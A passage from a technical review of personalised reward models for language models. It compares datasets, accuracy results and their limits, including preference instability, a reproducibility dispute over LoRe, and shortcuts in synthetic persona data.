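Half of the users are reserved for testing. A method can learn from the earliest 50% of a test user's pairs, use the next 20% to choose its settings, and must predict the final 30%. The median Chatbot Arena user has only seven pairs, which leaves about two to predict. Chatbot Arena's 89 test users have roughly 270 pairs to predict in total, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six points. PRISM's 378 test users have about ten times as many, which reduces the margin to about two points.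 The true margins are probably wider because pairs from the same person are related.

### When the answers are too alike

People can only choose between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the models nearly always write secular replies, collecting more comparisons won't reveal this difference in preferences.

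To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, each with two answers expressing opposite values, one balanced answer, and one ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

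In all five countries, people's choices varied widely along both dimensions. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 recent language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to score the answers on the same dimensions. In English, every model leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and the models' range covered only 41% of people's scores.

Some of the spread in participants' scores is probably noise. Each person's score on a dimension is based on about seven choices, and someone choosing at random would typically score about 0.15 away from the midpoint of the 0-to-1 scale. But random choice can't explain why the models all lean in the same direction.

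Developers usually generate candidate answers independently, by asking one or more models the same question several times with some randomness in word choice. Averaged across the models, a set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because different wording doesn't necessarily express different values.

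Negatively correlated sampling instead makes each answer depend on the others. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking one model, in a single request, to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". Once the model has written a secular answer, it is less likely to write another in the same set, which is what "negatively correlated" means. The request doesn't name any values, yet the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional answer, independent sampling would need about 23 answers per set to reach 60%.

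Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more varied candidates make preferences easier to learn. They used PRISM's prompts to compare three sets of answers: ordinary samples from one model, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. In each set, a GPT-4o judge picked the answers closest to one particular value, simulating a person who always wanted that value. They then tuned policies on these choices in several ways, including DPO, and the same judge compared each tuned policy with the original.

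Policies tuned on ordinary samples or the original PRISM answers won only about half of their comparisons, so they had learned almost nothing. Those tuned on negatively correlated samples won about 70% to 90%. No people took part, and the judge that chose the training answers also evaluated the results, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would prefer the tuned policies. But the judge and the prompts were the same throughout and only the candidate answers differed, which is good evidence that the candidates were the obstacle. If a personalised reward model does poorly on PRISM, the answers in the dataset may be as much the cause as the method.

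The same shortage limits best-of-N. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, even 16 ordinary drafts would include a traditional answer only about half the time.

### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, the annotator picks one of four answers. At the start of a conversation, three of the four come from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth is an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

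Annotators wrote some of the prompts, but many of the opening prompts were shared. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so differences in topic can't explain their disagreements. PReF can therefore use real choices on these prompts instead of simulated ones. Pairwise calibration can use them too, although with ten annotators and a true split of 60/40, the observed share is still typically off by about 15 percentage points.

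The dataset also has more information about each person than PRISM does. The median annotator held 26 conversations and made 67 choices, compared with 6 conversations and 19 rated turns in PRISM. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

People pick one answer out of four, so the dataset, unlike PRISM, doesn't show how much they preferred that answer or how they would rank the other three. The answers are also unusually varied by design. A reward model may easily predict choices between a religious and a secular answer but do poorly on the subtler differences between an ordinary policy's drafts. And because the answers were sampled with a request for diverse values, the data may reveal less about tastes in humour or layout.

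### Summaries sorted by annotator

The older TL;DR dataset instead contains a great many choices from very few people. Its annotators compared short summaries of Reddit posts. Because the records show who made each choice, researchers can treat each annotator as a user. Rezk and colleagues train on data from ten annotators, with an average of 2,097 pairs each, then adapt to 31 others with 100 pairs each.

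All ten annotators do the same task, so their preferences are less likely to differ because they asked for different things. There is also enough data to train a reward model for a single person. But ten people can show only a few of the ways tastes vary, and Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in this data as matters of style. Success on this data is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle disagreements about religion or politics.

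| Dataset | People | Judgements per person | Overlap between people | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Median of 19 rated turns | Almost none | Taste mixed with topic; short answers from 2023 models |
| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM part | 723 | Median of 22 pairs | Almost none | As above; filters remove easy pairs |
| PersonalRewardBench, Chatbot Arena part | 131 | Median of 7 pairs | Almost none | Very few test pairs; frequent visitors only |
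| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median of 67 choices among four answers | At least 10 people on each of 2,582 prompts | Unusually varied answers; no strength of preference |
| TL;DR, as split by Rezk and colleagues | 41 | Average of 2,097 pairs for 10 people, 100 for 31 | Same task, but the split does not rely on shared pairs | One task; few people; mostly style |

### How unstable choices limit accuracy

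Better datasets can't remove the noise in people's own choices, which limits how accurate any reward model can be.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of how consistent people's own preferences are over time. Ten people compared pairs of answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices first marked "slightly better" were less stable than those marked "much better", and the researchers then used only the "much better" choices to test reward models.

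What this means for accuracy depends on how the instability is distributed. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite in any pair with probability p, independently each time. Two choices then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. A perfect model of this person would always predict the usual favourite and be right 80% of the time. But the same 68% could come from someone who is completely sure about 36% of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. The best possible accuracy for that person is only 68%. Any other mixture of clear and unclear pairs falls between these two figures.

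A sample of 75 comparisons is small, and the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points either way. Still, it is more sensible to judge accuracy against a ceiling of roughly 70% to 80% than against 100%. The ceiling would be lower on a benchmark such as PersonalRewardBench if the filters mainly remove the pairs people are most certain about. Instability also makes it harder to learn about a new user. If each choice matches the user's usual preference 80% of the time, five choices will all match it only 33% of the time.

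In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for cases where one participant had rated answers to nearly identical prompts. They found 683 such pairs of ratings, and 136 of them (20%) were at least 15 points apart. For the median participant, the share was 56.4%. The gap suggests that participants with many repeats were more consistent and so pulled down the overall rate.

Not all 136 cases are real inconsistencies. In 70 of them, the prompts matched but the answers differed, so a different rating could be reasonable. In 44 cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical, but the ratings still differed by 35 points on average. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

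Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of these 44 cases as "non-attitudes", in which the person had no real preference but had to give a rating anyway. They call another 14 "constructed preferences", judgements formed on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. For example, the neutral answer about Kanye West could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. The researchers based these labels on their own reading of each case. They also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common either kind is in PRISM as a whole.

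Someone's ratings can also change without their preference changing. A person in a more generous mood may raise every score by 20 points and keep the same favourite. But the favourite can depend on how people are asked. Kirk and colleagues report that in PRISM-X, people's ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the best one only 68.8% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether people have stable preferences before personalising anything to them. They accept that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for unstable choices that come from weak preferences, which it represents as small gaps in scores. But they point out that it does not cover a person whose answer depends on wording or is arbitrary.

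Removing inconsistent annotators from the data can skew the range of views a pluralistic reward model learns. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, out of 100, than the other half did. Filtering out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter would remove some noise, but also some of the people with a more permissive view. Whether it improves reward models is still an open question.

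## Predicting the choices of real individuals

Personalised reward models have mostly failed to beat a well-trained pooled model at predicting what PRISM participants chose, though the best recent ones beat it by one to five percentage points. Personalised models have done better on TL;DR, where each annotator made far more choices. Published accuracies on PRISM range from 49% to 78%, and much of that spread comes from the choice of test pairs and the quality of the pooled baseline.

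### PersonalRewardBench

On the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench, Ryan and colleagues found that GPO scored 55–56%, VPL 58% and PAL 54–57%, depending on the size of the underlying Llama model. Language models acting as judges scored 51–58%. An ordinary pooled Bradley-Terry model scored 62–64%.

This gap exaggerates the weakness of the personalised methods. The pooled model needs no examples from each user, so the researchers could train it on all the unfiltered data, about 43,500 pairs for PRISM. They could not do this for GPO, VPL and PAL.

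In a fairer test of personalisation, Ryan and colleagues added each user's SynthesizeMe persona to the pooled model's input and fine-tuned the same Llama models again.

| Llama model | PRISM, pooled | PRISM, with persona | Chatbot Arena, pooled | Chatbot Arena, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.7% | 61.5% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 8B | 64.3% | 63.1% | 68.3% | 67.3% |
| 70B | 63.5% | 64.0% | 71.5% | 72.2% |

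The margins of error are about 1.7 points for PRISM and more than five for Chatbot Arena, so none of these differences means much. Adding examples of the user's past choices to the persona made no clear difference either, giving 61–63% on PRISM and 67–72% on Chatbot Arena.

One reason may be that the personas contain little information specific to the individual. PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from an AI, so Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate whether each persona strongly matched its participant's statement. Personas written by the 70B model were rated as strong matches 56% of the time, compared with about 46% when they were paired with randomly chosen participants.

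Personas and examples helped the judges, which had no training on these datasets. The best version of SynthesizeMe raised the 70B judge's accuracy on PRISM from 54.4% to 57.8%, while a demographic description of the user left it at 53.9%. Some of that gain probably comes from information about PRISM participants in general, since examples of what one participant liked also show what participants tend to like. The pooled model has already learned these shared preferences from thousands of pairs.

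### A personalised model that came out ahead

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reason about the user before scoring an answer. The model reads a sample of the user's past choices, writes a persona and a weighted list of criteria suited to the current question, and scores each answer against them. In training, it first imitates reasoning written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for predicting choices correctly and for covering users' stated preferences, and a last stage focuses on hard cases.

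At 8B, P-GenRM scored 65.3% on PRISM, against 63.3% for a pooled model, and 72.7% on Chatbot Arena, against 67.2%. At 70B, it led by 2.8 points on PRISM and 2.3 on Chatbot Arena. The PRISM leads are more than twice their standard errors, but the 70B lead on Chatbot Arena is smaller than its standard error. For each answer, averaging 16 scores based on the user's own history and eight based on the histories of similar users raised the 8B model to 68.1% on PRISM and 75.9% on Chatbot Arena.

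It's hard to say how much of this comes from personalisation, because P-GenRM also reasons at length and has learned from a much stronger model, while the pooled model outputs a number straight away. The missing control is the same reasoning model with no information about the user. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran a similar test, in which P-GenRM scored answers using only the histories of eight similar users. Accuracy fell to 57.7% on PRISM and 66.9% on Chatbot Arena, so the model relies on the user's own history. But using other people's histories can reduce accuracy more than using none, so we can't tell from these figures what an impersonal P-GenRM would score.

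### The dispute over LoRe

LoRe reports the largest published gain on PRISM. Bose and colleagues split 1,286 participants in half, learned the base rewards from one half, and fitted weights for each person in the other half from about four examples. LoRe predicted the new users' remaining choices with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for the pooled model, 59.0% for PAL and 58.2% for VPL.

That would be remarkable, because if people's inconsistency caps accuracy at roughly 70–80%, four choices were enough for LoRe to learn most of what there was to learn about a stranger.

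Two later groups did not find the gain. Rezk and colleagues report that LoRe's released code does not reproduce the published results, and in their own reimplementation LoRe scored well below the pooled model. The reimplementation fine-tunes a language model with half a billion parameters, whereas the original used frozen representations from a much larger reward model, so it is not an exact repeat. Bose and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly.

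*One Adapts to Any* (2026) follows the original LoRe experiment more closely. It selects and splits participants the same way, uses frozen representations from a reward model in the same family, and repeats the experiment over 20 random splits. On new users, LoRe scored 63.1%, VPL 64.0%, and both GPO and the pooled model 64.2%. The GPO and VPL scores support the suspicion that the two methods' large deficits on PersonalRewardBench came from unequal training.

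Bose and colleagues included a reference model that had learned from neither half of the participants. Averaged over 20 random splits, it should do equally well on both halves, but it scored 58.8% on one and 57.3% on the other. In *One Adapts to Any*, the older of two such models scored 59.5% on each. PAL's accuracy on users it had trained on also fell, from 70.8% in the original experiment to 61.7% in the rerun. The discrepancy is therefore not limited to LoRe, and may come from how the original experiment prepared or split its data.

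*One Adapts to Any* proposes one of the methods it compares, Meta Reward Modeling, so its comparison is not independent. Like LoRe, the method gives each person their own weights on shared base rewards. But it is trained to find a common starting point from which one small adjustment, based on a few of a person's choices, improves the predictions. Predictions for a new user with little data therefore stay close to what most people like. The method scored 65.2% on new PRISM users, one point above the pooled model. That version used newer representations than most of the other methods did, and with the older ones its lead was 0.7 points.

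### How PRISM can give both 58% and 78%

Rezk and colleagues reimplemented several methods on PRISM and tested them on 139 new users. In their main results, the pooled model reached 77.9% and the personalised ones ranged from 52.8% for a small separate network per user to 74.3% for PReF. The pooled score is about 20 points higher than VPL's 58% on PersonalRewardBench, a gap so large that the two scores look as if they came from different datasets.

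Most of the explanation is in their appendix. To save computing time, the main results use one test pair per user, so the 77.9% is based on 139 pairs, with a margin of error of about seven points. On the full test set, the pooled model scored 64.5%, PReF 62.7%, PAL 62.5%, VPL 60.3% and LoRe 56.5%. All nine models did worse on the full set, by 3 to 13 points. A model that is right 64.5% of the time would score 78% on 139 random pairs less than once in a thousand tries, so the single pairs were probably easier than most. The pooled model still leads on the full set, but its margin over the best personalised model shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.8.

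The two headline numbers also come from different kinds of model, 58% from a personalised one and 78% from a pooled one. The pooled scores agree closely once the tests are large enough, at 62–64% on PersonalRewardBench, 64.2% in *One Adapts to Any* and 64.5% here. Ryan and colleagues let the pooled model train on the test users' earlier choices, while the other two tested it on new people, but this difference seems to matter little. In *One Adapts to Any*, the pooled model scored 64.3% on people whose earlier choices it had seen and 64.2% on the rest.

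Filtering affects some models' scores more than others'. A Llama 8B judge with SynthesizeMe prompts scored about 55% on PersonalRewardBench and 63.4% on the less filtered pairs in *One Adapts to Any*, while the pooled models scored 64% on both. This is consistent with how the benchmark's last filter works, since it removes more pairs that are easy for language-model judges than pairs that are easy for fine-tuned models.

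### Many labels from few people

The pattern changes on TL;DR. In Rezk and colleagues' experiment, with about 100 preference pairs from each new annotator, PAL scored 87.0% and LoRe 82.6%, against 73.7% for the pooled model. Even a small separate network for each annotator reached 76.8%. But two other personalised methods, VPL (68.7%) and PReF (65.3%), scored below the pooled model.

Other researchers found smaller gains from LoRe on data from the same source. When Bose and colleagues trained on 100 pairs from each of 20 annotators, LoRe beat the pooled model on new annotators by 66.2% to 60.0%. With 150 pairs each, the pooled model improved to 64.3% and LoRe only to 66.7%, so the lead fell from 6.2 points to 2.4. In *One Adapts to Any*, the pooled model scored 67.8% with 100 pairs each, and LoRe led by less than a point. LoRe's accuracy hardly differs between these experiments, so its advantage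 depends mostly on the pooled model's accuracy.

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the five most prolific TL;DR annotators and varied the amount of training data. Their strongest method applies P-DPO's user embeddings to a separate reward model.

| Training samples | Pooled | Separate model per person | User embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59% | 56% | 57% |
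| 10,000 | 60% | 61% | 66% |
| 35,000 | 64% | 62% | 68% |

With 1,000 samples (apparently per person, since the five annotators made about 179,000 judgements in all), personalisation didn't help. With 35,000, the embedding gained four points, but a separate model for each person still did worse than the pooled one. So even for people who have made tens of thousands of choices, a model seems to predict better if it also learns from others. An off-the-shelf reward model with no training on TL;DR scored 65%, which makes the practical gain closer to three points.

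Annotators may differ little in their individual taste for these summaries. Dong and colleagues found that the majority verdict matches each annotator's own choice 81–87% of the time. This is somewhat inflated, because each annotator's vote counts towards the majority. Still, a pooled model with 64% or 74% accuracy has a good deal left to learn about the annotators' shared taste, and a personalised model that beats it may partly be learning that shared taste more efficiently.

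The next table compares the best personalised reward model in each experiment with that experiment's pooled model. For studies that tested several model sizes, it shows the 8B results.

| Data | Study | Pooled | Best personalised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, filtered | Ryan and colleagues | 64.3% | 63.1% (SynthesizeMe) | −1.2 |
| PRISM, filtered | Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 63.3% | 65.3% (P-GenRM, single score) | +2.0 |
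| PRISM, new users | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% (LoRe) | +10.0 |
| PRISM, new users | *One Adapts to Any* | 64.2% | 65.2% (Meta Reward Modeling) | +1.0 |
| PRISM, new users | Rezk and colleagues, full test set | 64.5% | 62.7% (PReF) | −1.8 |
| TL;DR, new users | Bose and colleagues, 100 pairs each | 60.0% | 66.2% (LoRe) | +6.2 |
| TL;DR, new users | *One Adapts to Any*, 100 pairs each | 67.8% | 69.6% (Meta Reward Modeling) | +1.8 |
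| TL;DR, new users | Rezk and colleagues | 73.7% | 87.0% (PAL) | +13.3 |
| TL;DR, known users | Dong and colleagues | 64% | 68% (user embedding) | +4 |

For each of the three gains of more than five points, either no one else has reproduced the result or the gain shrank against a stronger baseline.

### Disagreement and consistency

Dong and colleagues ran the same methods on two datasets with simulated users, which let them compare gains across very different levels of disagreement. In P-SOUPS, a language model simulates six users with deliberately opposed tastes. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models serve as the users.

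| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Pooled | User embedding | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 5 people | 49% | 27% | 64% | 68% | 4 points |
| Personal-LLM, 8 simulated users | 87% | 16% | 74% | 88% | 14 points |
| P-SOUPS, 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 49% | 86% | 37 points |

On P-SOUPS, the pooled model can do no better than chance because users' choices are evenly split on nearly every pair. Dong and colleagues conclude that the level of disagreement in a dataset predicts how much personalisation can help.

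Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, however, because Personal-LLM has fewer closely divided pairs than TL;DR but a gain more than three times as large. Consistency probably explains part of the difference. A reward model simulating a user always makes the same choice when shown the same pair, so each choice is reliable evidence of its preferences, and a good enough predictor could in principle reach 100% accuracy. Human annotators contradict themselves, which makes their choices less reliable evidence and lowers the maximum achievable accuracy. Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the users' own consistency. On PRISM, a pooled model reaches 64% and the maximum is perhaps 70–80%, so the gap is about 6 to 16 points. Better knowledge of shared preferences could close some of that gap without any personalisation.

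An average can also obscure results for the users who stand to gain most. One of the eight Personal-LLM users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. The embedding method reached 57%, and a separate model for that user alone reached 71%. The embedding method had the highest average across users, but it was less accurate than the separate model here, presumably because it also uses data from the other seven.

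Methods that predict simulated users well don't always predict real people well. With only 30 preference pairs, GPO predicted a new simulated user's choices in Personal-LLM with 83% accuracy, against 74% for the pooled model. It did not beat the pooled model on the real TL;DR annotators with any amount of data.

### Safety and reasoning

A reward model trained on one person's preferences might get worse at other things, such as scoring a refusal above instructions for making a weapon. Dong and colleagues call this a "personalization tax". To measure it, they took a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fine-tuned it on each preference dataset and tested it again.

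| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% |
| TL;DR, separate model per person | 93% | 84% |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 83% | 75% |
| Personal-LLM, separate model per user | 88% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS, separate model per user | 82% | 77% |

Fine-tuning on narrow or contradictory preferences, rather than personalisation itself, seems to cause the safety and reasoning losses of up to 20% that Dong and colleagues attribute to personalisation. On P-SOUPS, separate models lost ten points of safety, while the pooled model lost 22. The pooled model also lost more than the separate models on the other two datasets. A third version, which receives only a user ID and failed to learn the P-SOUPS users' tastes, lost 22 points of safety and 30 of reasoning. Contradictions would hurt a pooled model most, since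 it has to fit opposite verdicts on the same pair of responses.

The separate models for the real annotators showed no loss on the test. But these annotators were five people comparing summaries of Reddit posts, which was unlikely to teach a reward model anything unsafe. The test also measures how the reward model ranks answers, not what a policy trained with it would write. Someone who consistently prefers dangerous answers would presumably get a reward model that ranks them higher.

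### When personalisation helps prediction

An example shows why the number of labels per person matters so much. Suppose half of a population picks the briefer answer 60% of the time and the other half picks the longer one 60% of the time. A pooled model would be right about half the time, while a model given each person's leaning would be right 60% of the time.

Now suppose the model must infer the leaning from past choices, using whichever side the person picked more often and guessing if there is a tie. With four choices, it identifies the leaning correctly only 65% of the time, so its accuracy is 0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 40% = 53%, a gain of three of the possible ten points. With 100 choices, it identifies the leaning 98% of the time and gains nearly all ten. Real models have a harder task because they must also learn that people differ over brevity. The small or absent gains on PRISM are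 about what one should expect with four choices per person.

Identifying a stronger leaning takes fewer labels. If people followed their leaning 90% of the time, four choices would identify it in more than 97% of cases. Strong, stable disagreement therefore makes each choice more informative, and it also leaves more for a personalised model to gain.

Shared prompts should also help, because differences between users' choices then can't come from differences in topic. PReF depends on shared prompts most directly, and it did worse than the pooled model when Rezk and colleagues trained it on PRISM's real judgements instead of simulated ones. The other evidence for shared prompts is indirect. Users in TL;DR, P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM share a task or a set of prompts, but each also supplies far more labels than PRISM participants did, so these experiments can't separate the effect of sharing from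 the effect of having more labels. Researchers could separate them using Community Alignment, by training on equal numbers of choices per person with and without the prompts that many annotators share.

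## Preference sets made with synthetic personas, and why gains on them can be larger

Researchers who need many choices per person on shared prompts can get them cheaply by writing synthetic personas, which are made-up user profiles, and using a language model to label which answers each user would prefer. Personalised reward models usually beat pooled ones by much wider margins on such data than on real people's choices, partly because of how researchers build the data.

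### Building PERSONA

Researchers can't easily go back to PRISM's participants to ask about a new policy, but simulated users are always available. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) therefore built a synthetic counterpart to PRISM with 1,586 personas.

Each persona starts from an individual record in a US Census Bureau survey, so its age, job, income and household all come from one respondent. The researchers add personality scores that follow published frequencies, and values and quirks from a hand-made list. GPT-4 discards about 8.5% of the profiles as contradictory and fills in open-ended details such as lifestyle. The finished personas include a 73-year-old retired manager from the Philippines, a liberal who gardens and talks with her hands, and a ten-year-old who hums while she concentrates.

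Castricato and colleagues kept 3,868 of the 8,011 opening prompts in PRISM, dropping very short ones, ones without a question mark, and ones that GPT-4 judged unlikely to divide opinion. They gave each persona 200 prompts at random. Random assignment removes a weakness of PRISM, where people chose their own subjects and a model could learn which subjects a person asks about instead of which responses they prefer.

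For each prompt, GPT-4 first writes an answer without seeing the persona's profile. It then criticises that answer from the persona's point of view and rewrites it. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the preferred one. It has 200 pairs for each of 1,586 personas, or 317,200 in total, half of them for training.

Castricato and colleagues assume that a persona always prefers the answer written for it, instead of having a person or model choose between the two answers. When they did have GPT-4 role-play the personas and choose, its choices matched the assumption 96% of the time.

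If the rewritten answer always wins, a pooled reward model can do well by learning to recognise rewritten answers, without knowing anything about the persona. The rewriting prompt makes this easier because it includes the statement that the persona likes short answers and the requirement that the revision be shorter than the original. A model that always picked the shorter answer might be right nearly every time. Castricato and colleagues report no pooled baseline, so the size of this effect is unknown, but on the pairs as published, a personalised model might do almost no better than a pooled one. The problem goes away if several simulated users judge the same pair, which is how later researchers have used the method.

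To check GPT-4's role-playing, 80 people each imitated one of 20 personas, with four people per persona, and answered ten questions. GPT-4's agreement with their majority answer was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If both answers were equally common, that would mean agreeing on 80% to 90% of questions. The participants were also guessing how someone with the profile would answer, so the check shows that GPT-4's answers are similar to other people's guesses, but not that a person with that profile would make those choices.

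PERSONA compares its population with the census, which many studies don't do. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models, including PERSONA. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and 43% aimed at an undefined "general population". In 60%, the interaction was entirely artificial, such as a bare list of political views that no real user would type. Even a population that matches the census may not match real preferences, because two people with the same age, job and politics can want very different answers.

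### Other invented users

Shenfeld and colleagues built a simpler set, called Attributes, to test PReF. It has seven categories of style, including length, formality and humour, each with two opposite traits. A user is any combination of two traits from different categories, such as concise and humorous, which gives 84 users. GPT-4o writes pairs of answers with contrasting traits, then judges the same 100 pairs for each user. Its instructions for each user simply name the two traits to prefer.

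PersonalLLM (the dataset that Dong and colleagues call Personal-LLM) uses existing reward models, or weighted mixtures of them, as its users instead of profiles. These users disagree because the reward models' makers trained them differently. Chakraborty and colleagues' test of MaxMin-RLHF has only two groups, a majority that prefers positive film reviews and a minority that prefers concise ones.

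*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) involves people more directly. It expanded 20 real user profiles into 1,700 personas and used 200 of them for a benchmark of 8,298 test cases. Nine annotators read a persona's profile and picked the answer that suited it best, so they were judging for somebody else, as in PERSONA's check. The easy cases pair a well-personalised answer with a generic or ill-fitting one. The medium and hard cases pair two personalised answers, and the hard ones are those on which the annotators agreed less. Tao and colleagues dropped the pairs with the lowest agreement.

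The remaining 1,500 or so personas supplied 10,000 training pairs, in which the preferred answer is always the one GPT-4o-mini wrote with the persona's profile, and the rejected answer is the one it wrote without it. Adding these pairs to some general helpfulness data raised a small reward model's accuracy from 49.8% to 69.6%. Most of the improvement was on easy cases. For questions written for a specific persona, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 85.9% on easy cases and from 54.7% to 57.1% on hard ones. Two larger models showed the same pattern.

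This preference set also has a shortcut, in the opposite direction from PERSONA's. Tao and colleagues had an existing reward model rate how wordy each answer was, and the answer it rated wordier was the right one in 84% of the easy persona-specific cases. The new reward models may have learned to prefer detailed, personalised-looking text. Tao and colleagues don't report a control trained on the same pairs without the profiles, which would have settled this.

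| Dataset | Who the users are | Who decides the preference | Headline gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSONA | 1,586 census-based profiles | Assumed: the rewritten answer wins | None reported for a reward model | – |
| Attributes | 84 pairs of style traits | GPT-4o | Win rate more than 25 points higher with PReF | Pooled reward model |
| PersonalLLM, as used by Dong and colleagues | 8 reward models | The reward models | 14 points of accuracy with user embeddings | Pooled reward model |
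| MaxMin-RLHF | A majority and a minority group | Each group's set criterion | Over 33% in the minority's win rate | Ordinary pooled training |
| PersonaFeedback | 200 profiles | 9 people imitating the persona | 20 points of accuracy for the smallest model | General helpfulness data only |

(The win rates for Attributes come from a language-model judge.)

### Where the extra gain comes from

Personalisation can help only where people's preferences differ, and designers of synthetic sets build in such differences. PERSONA keeps only controversial prompts. The Attributes set pairs answers with contrasting styles, so someone nearly always prefers each one. In ordinary use, many prompts have one answer that almost everyone would prefer.

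In a controlled experiment with PRISM's prompts, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that policies learned almost nothing from ordinary answers and much more from deliberately varied ones. This shows that contrast between answers makes preferences easier to learn. But the experiment trained policies towards one value at a time, so it doesn't measure the gain over a pooled model.

A role-playing model that sees the same profile and the same pair again will almost always choose the same answer, so its labels have almost no noise. PReF's code also turns off the randomness in the model's output. By contrast, people repeated their choice only 68% of the time in the small retest described earlier. A model learns more from consistent labels and can reach a higher maximum score on them. This follows from simple arithmetic, but the size of the effect is still an inference. None of these studies has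 isolated it, for example by randomly flipping a quarter of the labels in a synthetic set and measuring how much of the gain remains.

**Preferences stated in the profile.** A synthetic persona's preferences are whatever the role-playing model infers from a page of text. In Attributes, the text states those preferences directly. A real person's choices also depend on moods, memories and habits that no profile contains, so a reward model has more to learn and the patterns are less regular.

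PersonaFeedback gives some direct evidence that language models acting as judges can use stated preferences more easily than implied ones. Tao and colleagues asked models to pick the better answer when given the persona's profile, relevant items from the persona's past, or neither. The profile helped consistently, but the past items, from which the models had to infer the preferences, mostly did no better than giving neither. It's only an inference that the same effect inflates results for methods such as PReF, which learn from choices and never see the profile.

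Gains can be larger on synthetic sets partly because each persona has many labels. PERSONA has 100 training pairs per persona and Attributes has 100 judgements per user, several times the median for real people on either part of PersonalRewardBench. On Attributes, PReF's score rose from 77% with five answers from a new user to 85% with twenty. The amount of data also matters with real people. On TL;DR, Dong and colleagues' user embeddings beat the pooled model only with the larger amounts of training data.

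PERSONA uses one model family, GPT-4, as both user and judge. GPT-4 writes the answers, rewrites them and evaluates the results. If its predictions of what a retired gardener likes are wrong, a policy can still score well by matching them, and no later step will detect the error.

A related fault, which has been clearly demonstrated, is that a language-model judge can reward the mere appearance of personalisation. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told Qwen 3.5 27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. When gpt-oss-120b rated how personalised the answers were on a scale of 1 to 10, the average rose from 1.90 to 8.89. When the judge was also given a full persona to compare against, the average still rose, but only from 0.81 to 1.78. (0.81 is below the bottom of the scale, so the judge evidently didn't always follow its instructions.) Because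 the writer and the judge were different models, the experiment doesn't measure any extra effect of using the same model family for both.

### An illustrative model of the gain

A small calculation shows how these sources combine. Suppose a population has two equally common types of user, who prefer the same answer on a share s of pairs and opposite answers on the rest. Each user picks the answer their type prefers with probability q. A personalised model knows what each type prefers but identifies a given user's type correctly only with probability t.

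On the pairs where the types agree, the pooled and personalised models make the same prediction, so neither has an advantage. Where they disagree, the pooled model is right half the time. The personalised model is right with probability tq + (1 − t)(1 − q), because even a wrong guess about the type pays off when the user makes an untypical choice. Subtracting one half and multiplying by the share of disputed pairs gives

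gain over pooling = (1 − s)(2t − 1)(q − 0.5)

If a personalised model always identifies the type, its gain on a synthetic set with s = 0.3 and q = 0.98 is 0.7 × 0.48, or 34 points. For real people, s = 0.8 and q = 0.75 might be more realistic, and the same model would gain 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 points. The gain shrinks only because the population has changed. Less reliable choices alone (q = 0.75) would reduce it from 34 points to about 18, and rarer disagreement alone (s = 0.8) would reduce it to about 10.

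The gap widens further when the model has to work out a user's type from past choices, because agreement between types and noise in the choices make them less informative. Suppose the model has four past choices, counts only those on which the types disagree, and guesses if there is a tie.

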